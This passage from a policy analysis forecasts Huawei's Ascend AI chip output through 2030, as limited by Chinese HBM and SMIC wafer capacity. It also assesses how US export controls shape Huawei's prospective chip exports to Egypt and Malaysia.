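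The government may want HBM more than CXMT does, and state funds own much of the company. Wang and colleagues already include government pressure in their forecast of 100,000 wspm. CXMT could reach that figure without Beijing pushing harder than they expect, but it will fall short if Beijing lets the company pursue profit.

Total DRAM capacity is less of a problem. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafer starts per month in 2030. Wang and colleagues now expect it to reach 500,000 by the end of 2028.

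### What would change the 2028 figure most

The next table varies one assumption at a time. Epoch AI calculated the first and last rows, and the others scale its result in proportion.

| Change to the 2028 baseline | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | just under 1 million |
| CXMT's wafer ramp runs a year late | about 0.5 million |
| Usable memory per wafer stays at its 2026 level | about 0.5 million |
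| Both of these | about 0.3 million |
| CXMT gives HBM twice as many wafers | about 2 million |
| Huawei puts half as much HBM in each chip | about 2 million |
| Huawei adds a million 960PRs without HBM | about 2 million |
| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply | about 11 million |

Smaller errors in the other assumptions have little effect on the forecast. Output in 2028 would be about 14% lower if the lag were eight months, and 20% lower if Huawei got half of CXMT's HBM rather than 65%.

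Huawei's most practical way to beat the baseline is to make more chips without HBM, like the 950PR. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap through 2029. But the September 2026 roadmap includes the 960PR, which has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. Eight HBM3 stacks could provide the 960PR's 192 GB at more than twice its bandwidth, so it probably uses cheaper memory.

A million 960PRs would need 192 million GB of memory. If ordinary DRAM gives three times as much usable memory per wafer as HBM does in the 2028 baseline, CXMT could supply this with about 10,000 wspm, under 3% of its other capacity. Memory would hardly limit 960PR output, but customers would still need DT chips for training and decode.

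Epoch AI's smuggling scenario is a stress test. Huawei would need 2.8 billion GB of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a quantity Epoch AI itself calls implausible. That is about 13 times the stockpile China built up before the 2024 controls and, by Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's memory use and market share, roughly 40% of all the HBM the world will make in 2028. It would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, and Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

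Smuggling that matched the domestic supply would double Huawei's output. This is easier to imagine, but it would still take 280 million GB in one year, more than the whole stockpile.

### How the limit moves from memory to the chips

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei's Chinese-memory output into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

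| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined gap in computing power | nearly 200× | about 100× |

The first gap narrows because CXMT starts from almost nothing, while the second widens because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei's 960DT will have 4 PFLOPS of FP4 compute and 288 GB of memory, or about 14 TFLOPS per GB. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 38 PFLOPS and 256 GB, or nearly 150 TFLOPS per GB.

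That second figure is a guess. Rubin Ultra was first reported to have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is now reportedly considering as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive. With 1 TB per chip, the same amount of HBM would give Nvidia only about a quarter as much computing power, and the advantage per GB would hardly change between 2026 and 2028. The shift from memory to chip performance therefore depends partly on how Nvidia responds to its own memory shortage.

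Huawei could respond in the same way by putting less memory in each chip. It could keep the full bandwidth by using shorter memory stacks, as in the 96 GB version of the 950DT. But it would then need more compute dies for the same total amount of memory, so output would again depend on how many dies SMIC can make.

### When SMIC's wafers could run short again

SMIC's wafer capacity shouldn't limit the 2028 baseline. The 950 and 960 both use the N+3 process, so a 960 with twice the speed probably needs about twice the silicon. At the yields used in the production arithmetic, making 980,000 960s would take about 5,000 to 8,000 wafer starts per month. That is a small part of the 80,000 per month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027, but it would use nearly all the wafers left for AI chips if China's capacity were still below 20,000 per month.

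Halving the memory per chip would double the requirement to 10,000–16,000 wspm, and a million 960PRs would add 5,000–8,000. The extreme smuggling case would require 55,000–90,000 wspm. SMIC also has to supply Huawei's phones and other AI chip companies, so it almost certainly couldn't make that many Ascend dies. Epoch AI allows for this by treating its figures as upper bounds if logic or packaging capacity runs out before memory does.

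A shortage is more likely around 2030. Epoch AI's rough estimate for that year assumes that China has 2 million DRAM wafer starts per month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the model's forecast of HBM capacity at the end of 2026, and enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Even that would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

These assumptions are generous. Other estimates that Epoch AI cites put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafer starts per month by the end of 2030, which would lower the result to about 8 to 13 million. The estimate also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that the chip has 16 PFLOPS at FP4 and 384 GB of memory. That is three times the 960DT's computing power per GB. At the 960DT's ratio, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

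If SMIC's transistors are 20% denser by then, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take 50,000 to 125,000 wspm at the same yields as before, or about 40,000 to 60,000 if the die yield rose to 70%. Wafers will become a serious limit again before Huawei reaches 18 million unless China expands its advanced capacity well beyond SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast or SMIC's yields improve a lot.

### The forecast that output would fall in 2026

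Forecasts in this field have a short and poor record. Patel and colleagues expected the memory shortage to cut Ascend output by roughly two-thirds in 2026, to 300,000 units at most, but later estimates show it rising.

Their forecast for the part they modelled was close to a later estimate from Epoch AI. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, or 32 million GB at 16 GB each. Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT implies about 34 million GB from CXMT if a fifth of the packages fail. Both may prove too high because CXMT is late in ramping up production.

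The forecast's biggest omission was the 950PR, which accounts for half the units in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. The stockpile of Korean HBM also seems to have lasted longer than predicted, partly because Huawei may have made fewer 910Cs in 2025 than the forecast assumed. And the 96 GB version of the 950DT lets Huawei make more chips with the HBM it has.

They predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that may still prove true. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips that need no foreign memory at 990,000.

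Output could also dip in 2027, a year later than predicted, because Huawei will no longer have the stockpile that supports most of the 910Cs in the 2026 estimate. If CXMT keeps to its schedule and yields improve steadily, Chinese HBM would support about 0.4–0.6 million H100-equivalents in 2027, depending on which version of the 950DT Huawei makes. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to 0.8–1.0 million H100-equivalents, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026. If CXMT runs a year late, the total would be nearer 0.5 million. Huawei could partly offset the drop by making more 950PRs, as it did in 2026.

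### Five million chips without a memory shortage

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die. That is about 17 times their forecast of 300,000, but the ratio exaggerates how much export controls cut production.

Huawei's actual output in 2026 is well above 300,000. Five million 910Cs are about 4 million H100-equivalents, four to eight times the 0.5–0.9 million that Huawei is likely to make.

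SMIC may not have enough wafers either. If Nikkei's sources are right about China's capacity, the wafers not used for phone chips would be enough for only 1.1 to 1.4 million 910Cs, or 0.9 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In that case, the memory shortage reduced Huawei's output by at most about half, and possibly by almost nothing.

Five million 910Cs would also have needed 640 million GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about a fifth of world supply in 2026 by Epoch AI's figures. Every large AI chip company wanted more HBM that year, and Nvidia was taking about half of it. Korean suppliers couldn't legally sell to Huawei even before December 2024, so lifting that month's rule wouldn't by itself have let them supply it.

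The estimate assumes all the other controls stay in place. Without the restrictions on chipmaking tools, SMIC could have had more wafers and better yields. Without the restrictions on foreign foundries, Huawei could have gone back to TSMC. And if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, many of them would, and Huawei might not have customers for 5 million Ascends. So if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC, the figure is an upper limit on the output Huawei lost to the memory shortage in 2026, but it can't be used to measure the combined effect of the controls.

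### The case for optimism about Huawei

Huawei plans to release a new Ascend chip every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than first planned, and the 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will have twice the expected FP4 speed.

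The earlier date would narrow the expected gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, based on comparing Rubin with the 950. Rubin is just under nine times as fast as the 960DT. But a chip that is ready in the first quarter may not ship in volume until much later. 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会* that the SuperPoDs built around the 960 will go on sale in the third and fourth quarters.

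Because N+4 will be only about 20% denser than N+3, most of the promised speed increase must come from putting more silicon in each package. The 970 should be four times as fast as the 950. If speed rises in line with the number of transistors, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, or roughly seven dies of the 950's size. If each die has a 95% chance of being attached successfully, only 70% of such packages would work. Huawei could use fewer, larger dies, but a larger share of them would have defects. It could also add circuits that speed up only low-precision arithmetic, which takes less silicon than doubling all the circuits.

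The 970 also needs 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. Wang and colleagues think that custom HBM that doesn't follow industry standards could let Huawei and CXMT close the bandwidth gap. Both companies will present memory research at a leading chip-design conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

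**Stacked logic.** LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon and bonding them face to face. The bonding method, called hybrid bonding, directly joins copper pads on the two surfaces. It allows far more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM, so signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. The phone chip that Huawei made this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than its predecessor. Huawei also reports that the chip can either use 41% less power or run at a 13% higher clock speed.

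Ascend won't use LogicFolding until the 990 in 2030. Phone chips are much easier to start with because they are small and give off little heat. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies, compared with about 1% for 800 mm² dies with the same defect density. Both figures assume Huawei bonds the dies without sorting them first. Testing them and stacking only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but placing single dies accurately is slower than bonding whole wafers.

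Huawei has some advantages in advanced packaging. China has a large packaging industry, the memory company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and US controls don't cover many of the key machines. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

Still, stacking doesn't save wafers, so it will do little to raise total output if SMIC is short of capacity. Nvidia's Feynman chip should also have stacked logic by 2028, on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's. LogicFolding may matter a great deal for Huawei in the 2030s, but it can add little to supply by 2030.

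Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks "the effective gap is narrowing" because whole systems now matter more than single chips. Huawei says its network can link up to a million processors. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the network raises the share of rated speed a 100,000-chip cluster uses in training from 20% to 35%. If that holds in practice, Huawei's customers would get 75% more work from the same chips, a larger gain than any other change on the roadmap would bring without using more memory or silicon.

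The claim needs independent testing. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI points out that Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. Distant chips have to share links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge that. Large clusters also use up scarce chips quickly. The 980,000 chips in the 2028 baseline would fill only about 63 full-size Atlas 960 SuperPoDs.

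### How other forecasts compare

Few other public forecasts go beyond 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations has a middle case of 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027 and a high case of 4 million. It started from high published estimates, or twice those, and multiplied them by two or slightly more each year, without modeling any input. It assumed growth of 50% a year for Nvidia.

| Forecast | Year | Ascend output | What drives it |
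|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 2027 | 2 million units, about 1.0 million H100-equivalents | past growth continues |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2027 | 4 million units, about 2.0 million H100-equivalents | twice the middle case |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | just under 1 million H100-equivalents | CXMT's and XMC's HBM |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | 18 times the HBM wafers of 2026, and a much faster chip |

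The Council on Foreign Relations' middle case is compatible with Epoch AI's model if many of the chips have no HBM. If CXMT stays on schedule, Chinese HBM could equip about 0.8 to 1.2 million 950DTs in 2027, and the rest of Huawei's chips would have to be 950PRs. The high case requires about 3 million 950PRs or a lot of smuggled memory. Even so, the Council puts Huawei's computing power at only 1% of Nvidia's in the middle case and 2% in the high case.

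Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* repeats a forecast that total Chinese AI chip shipments will grow from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028. It doesn't name the forecaster, so the forecast deserves little weight. If Huawei made half of those 5 million, that would be about 1.5 million more chips than Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support.

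TechInsights considers whether doubling SMIC's logic wafer capacity could help offset the controls. More wafers would immediately help Huawei make more PR chips, but they would add few of the stronger DT chips until CXMT supplies more HBM.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of demand gives a rough check on the 2030 figure. The bank expects the Chinese market to reach 646 billion yuan (about $90 billion) by 2030, according to The Straits Times. Epoch AI's optimistic case amounts to 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. If Huawei took the whole market, each chip would bring in only $20,000 to $30,000. That is not much more than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, which is an eighth as fast. Either computing power will become far cheaper in China by then, or Morgan Stanley expects a much smaller supply.

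## Orders and deliveries: how much AI hardware China can export

Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips to meet demand at home, so each one it exports makes a Chinese customer wait. It has been offering the chips abroad since 2025, but nobody has yet confirmed a delivery to a foreign data centre.

### The queue inside China

The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026. Liang noted at the time that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the investment bank Maybank, who puts the wait for the latest Ascend chips at more than a year, even for a prominent buyer like the AI developer DeepSeek. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

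A slow factory can cause a long wait as easily as high demand can, so waiting times don't measure how many chips customers want. Buyers in a shortage also tend to order more than they need, or to order from several suppliers and cancel later. DeepSeek's plans give a better idea of the scale of demand. The Straits Times reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026.

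Ho also points out that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, but that is probably the company-wide figure, which mostly reflects mature chips.

The Chinese government is partly responsible for the shortage. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, although it holds some US licences to do so. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, while urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that shipment amounts to 600,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2026 Ascend output will probably total 0.5–0.9 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese officials have held back roughly a year's worth of Huawei's production. Some of the customers now waiting for Ascends would presumably have bought H200s instead.

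Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei concedes that data on Nvidia's market share are hard to collect. The claim is plausible, mostly because Nvidia's sales have collapsed. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million accelerators in China in 2025 by IDC's count, while the highest credible estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million.

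### Demand from companies that rented abroad

Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that the rented chips supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for most large rentals of this kind.

The Institute for Progress had projected that this rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule stopped only the growth, Chinese companies would have to find 1.8 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. Huawei might make 0.8–1.0 million in 2027 if its memory supply grows on schedule, so replacing the lost growth would take about two years of output at that rate.

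The disruption began within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Nvidia then halted shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

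Not all of this demand will become Ascend orders. BIS may license some of the foreign data centres, and some companies will build less. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre expansion. The type of work also affects which chips companies need. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips more for running the finished models. A company that loses an Nvidia training cluster in Malaysia would need 950DTs or 910Cs to replace it, rather than the more plentiful 950PR.

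Competition for domestic chips will probably hurt start-ups most. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. Foreign customers would compete with all of them for the same chips.

### Foreign offers so far

Malaysia was the first country to announce an Ascend project. In May 2025 a deputy minister said the country would deploy 3,000 of the chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia.

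That summer Bloomberg reported that Huawei was approaching potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had only a couple of thousand processors to offer, and that these were 910Bs because it couldn't make enough of the better 910C. None of these approaches had led to a sale by late August 2026.

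| Market | Date | Chips | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | May 2025 | unspecified Ascends | 3,000 | announcement withdrawn after a day |
| Gulf states and South-East Asia | 2025 | 910B | a couple of thousand | no completed sale |
| South Korea | 2025 | 950 series, promoted at an event | not given | no known order |
| Latin America | 2026 | 950 series | not given | Huawei is studying whether to sell there |
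| Egypt | August 2026 | 1,408 950DTs, and 600 more 950DTs or 910Bs | 2,008 | Egypt has announced an Nvidia data centre; no public decision on Huawei's bid |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | 910C | unknown; the project's budget is $494 million | government is preparing one Chinese and one American system |

In Egypt, Huawei bid to build a cloud for training AI models and two smaller clusters for inference, and said it could finish within 12 months. The Egyptian government wanted the data centres for military, surveillance and other official uses, according to *هواوي تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Stan compares the 2,008 chips to a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. This is consistent with their rated total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, which equals that of about 275 to 295 Nvidia B300s, depending on which Huawei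 chip is used for inference.

The State Department nevertheless began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). A billion dollars wouldn't fill a 200-megawatt site with current Nvidia hardware, so it probably pays for the building or a first phase. But if Egypt spent only a quarter of it on chips at an assumed $40,000 each, it would get about 6,000 chips, with roughly twenty times the computing power Huawei offered. Egypt hasn't said it rejected Huawei's bid, so Huawei could still win a separate contract.

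The larger prospect is Malaysia's 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep sensitive government data on computers inside the country. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September 2026, Bloomberg's sources said the government was leaning towards the 910C but had signed nothing. One of them said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*.

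In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and asked him to include American companies in an AI project involving Huawei. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reports that Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. According to 凤凰网, the United States offered $50 million towards the American system, and Rubio proposed that a consortium of IBM, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business build it. Malaysian officials still have to decide which system will hold which data. Huawei therefore remains in the project but may no longer get most of the work.

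Nearly all the details of both deals come from Bloomberg's reporting. Other outlets repeated the stories widely, which adds no independent confirmation.

### The May 2025 guidance

Foreign buyers of Ascends also face a legal risk. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced guidance on Chinese AI chips, and said in its first press notice that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon softened this to a warning that using them might violate the controls.

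The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from buying, using, storing, financing, transporting or servicing an item subject to US export controls if they know that someone broke those controls in making or supplying it. BIS argued that any fast AI chip from a Chinese designer is probably subject to those controls, because the designer or the factory almost certainly used American software or machines. Making the chip or sending it to the designer would then have required a US licence. If nobody obtained one, a company in a third country that runs the chip may be breaking US law, even if it bought the chip openly and no American took part in the sale.

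This reasoning fits Ascend well because SMIC makes the dies with American tools, and Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through an intermediary that concealed the real customer. BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It didn't name the 950, which Huawei hadn't yet announced, but the guidance covers any chip above certain performance thresholds. One threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, and the 950 has about 8,000. A buyer can ask its supplier for proof of a licence. BIS also said it wouldn't pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

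The guidance created no new law, but it made ignorance hard for a buyer to plead. The maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion if Malaysia spent its whole budget on Ascends. The United States would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign government, but it has far more leverage over Telekom Malaysia and the banks and contractors involved, because they need American technology and dollars. China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, so a company in a third country could face threats from both governments.

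It is hard to know how many sales the guidance has prevented. Malaysia withdrew its first announcement a week after BIS issued the guidance, which suggests it had some effect, though the deputy minister's office gave no reason. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that no government has yet tested the guidance by openly defying it. Malaysia would do so if it installed 910Cs.

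### Did Huawei shelve its exports?

Reports from September 2026 on Huawei's overseas plans seem to contradict one another. On 17 September, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg article reporting that Huawei was exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt and leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its worldwide launch on hold.

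The two accounts are compatible if Huawei has postponed general sales abroad while still pursuing a few government projects. The Egyptian bid committed it to 2,008 chips over a year, whereas a general launch would require an ongoing supply for distributors and ordinary business customers in many countries. Government projects also have diplomatic value for Beijing, which ordinary sales to foreign companies mostly lack.

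Huawei's public statements are of limited help. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees in September that Ascend should be able to run every AI model "in China and beyond", in Bloomberg's paraphrase. That is a compatibility goal, which Huawei could meet without exporting any chips. The company declined to comment on the Egyptian bid and didn't respond to questions about Malaysia.

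Huawei's firmest commitment to foreign customers is to rent them computing power. Its cloud business planned to launch a service based on Ascend 950 clusters on 30 September in China and on 30 November in global markets, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A foreign company can rent such a cluster while the chips stay in China. When the contract ends, Huawei can give the capacity to a domestic customer, which it can't do with chips sold to Egypt. This makes renting a sensible way to build a foreign business during a shortage. But renting doesn't suit a government that wants its data kept at home, as Malaysia does, and it still uses computing power that Chinese customers want. It is also unclear whether BIS would treat renting an Ascend as using one.

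### How many chips could go abroad

Malaysia's $494 million budget caps the size of the largest known deal. At an assumed $20,000 a chip, it would buy about 24,700 chips, or 1.6% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The table shows this share at different prices and output levels, with 0.9 million chips as the low estimate of 2026 output.

| Assumed price per chip | Chips for the whole budget | Share of 1.5 million | Share of 0.9 million |
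|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 49,400 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| $20,000 | 24,700 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| $30,000 | 16,500 | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The middle price is close to the $21,000 per chip that Huawei reportedly charged for its 384-chip system, including servers and networking. A bare 910C may cost closer to $10,000, but Malaysia can't use bare chips. It also has to pay for a building, electricity, software and staff, and part of the money may now go to the American system. The true number is therefore probably well below 24,700.

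Even the full 24,700 chips would take only six to ten days of Huawei's 2026 output, and the Egyptian bid would take less than one day's. Chinese customers who already expect to wait a year would hardly notice the added delay. All the offers with known or calculable sizes, including Malaysia's withdrawn plan, total about 32,000 chips, or 2% to 4% of the year's output.

Malaysia's order is a little harder to fill because it is for the 910C, which depends on Huawei's stockpile of Korean memory. Making 24,700 of these chips would take about 250,000 memory stacks, allowing for packaging losses. That is nearly a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Huawei may have few stacks left by the time Malaysia places an order. If so, it would have to set chips aside now or supply 950DTs instead.

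Money would be a smaller obstacle. Subsidizing half the price of 24,700 chips would cost Beijing about $250 million, which is little for a government that treats chips as a national priority. Huawei has no pressing commercial reason to take the deal, which would bring in at most 4% of its expected 2026 AI chip revenue. It can also find buyers in China for all the chips it makes, at higher prices than before.

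If Huawei and Beijing agreed to set aside 5% of output for foreign projects, a share chosen only for illustration, they could export 45,000 to 75,000 chips a year. That would supply 22 to 37 projects the size of Egypt's, but only two or three the maximum size of Malaysia's. China could therefore support a handful of subsidised flagship projects despite the shortage, but it could not export on Nvidia's scale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Together those chips have the rated speed of about 240,000 H100s, which is between a quarter and a half of the combined rated speed of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

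The 950PR could eventually loosen this limit, since HBM probably doesn't restrict its output. But a foreign customer building its own data centre needs chips that can handle its entire workload, and Huawei offered Egypt the 950DT.

### If the United States doesn't sell, will Huawei?

Many opponents of export controls argue that the United States must sell AI chips abroad because Huawei will otherwise supply them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made this argument about China itself. According to The National, he believes Nvidia's sales would help keep the country dependent on US technology.

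Software is central to his case. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips build up years of code and habits that don't transfer easily to another company's hardware. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to learn Huawei's system, and each one who does makes it more useful to the next. Sales also pay for research. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that other governments would also turn to Chinese chips if they couldn't get American ones.

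The argument is partly right about China. The loss of Nvidia hardware has sent customers to Huawei, and DeepSeek is now adapting its models to Ascend. But the year-long waits show that Huawei hasn't replaced the lost supply. By Sigrid Wang's figures, Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and she thinks a complete halt to its H20 and H200 sales would leave Chinese chipmakers with "a huge gap to fill". Huang's case is also weakened because Washington licensed some H200 sales and Chinese officials held the chips back. An American offer to sell therefore doesn't guarantee that China will stay dependent.

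For the next year or two, most governments and companies that Washington prevents from buying Nvidia chips will have to make do with less computing power or wait, because Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap. Matching 50,000 Nvidia B300s would take more than 300,000 Huawei 950DTs, about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in all of 2026. The November 2026 rule also reduces the number of chips Huawei can spare for export, because Chinese companies that had been renting computing power in Malaysia will have to seek it in China instead.

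Supporters of exports can reply that who gets the first contracts matters more than the number of chips. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) argues that the Egyptian bid is valuable as a precedent, and compares it to Huawei's growth from a little-known supplier into the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. A first government customer shows others that the chips work and that a buyer can withstand US objections. Huawei is preparing for this kind of growth in Malaysia, where it plans to train 30,000 AI workers and develop 200 local partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). Engineers who learn on Ascend may well prefer it when they choose hardware for their own companies.

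Huawei's success in telecoms is only a partial guide to how it will do in AI chips. It won the telecoms market largely by delivering as much equipment as customers wanted at a low price, which it can't yet do with AI chips. A phone company that has bought one maker's base stations also has strong reasons to buy more from the same maker. But a data centre usually replaces its accelerators after about five years, and many AI programs rely on software that runs on more than one kind of chip, though often less well on Ascend. Malaysia's two systems suggest that a customer can take Huawei's hardware without giving up Nvidia's.

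Chinese technology companies' earlier deals in the Gulf have not led to large sales of computing power either. Lee describes dozens of agreements since 2018 between these companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many cover surveillance or smart cities, and the largest with a disclosed value is a $206 million joint venture.

Huawei's offers seem to have changed what Washington is willing to give. A bid for 2,008 chips led the State Department to assemble a rival consortium, and Malaysia's interest in the 910C brought an offer of $50 million. Other governments can see that inviting Huawei to bid may get them better terms from the US, whether or not they want Ascends. These cases support a modest version of the pro-export argument, that US companies can keep Huawei out of particular projects by competing for them. They don't show that a customer refused US chips will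 buy from Huawei instead, and they give no reason to sell Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies.

China could export more AI chips by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100-equivalents that year. A tenth of that, 1.2 million, would exceed its entire 2026 output. A customer that buys a few thousand chips now could place a large order then, but how much of that order Huawei could fill would still depend on Chinese demand, which will also have grown.
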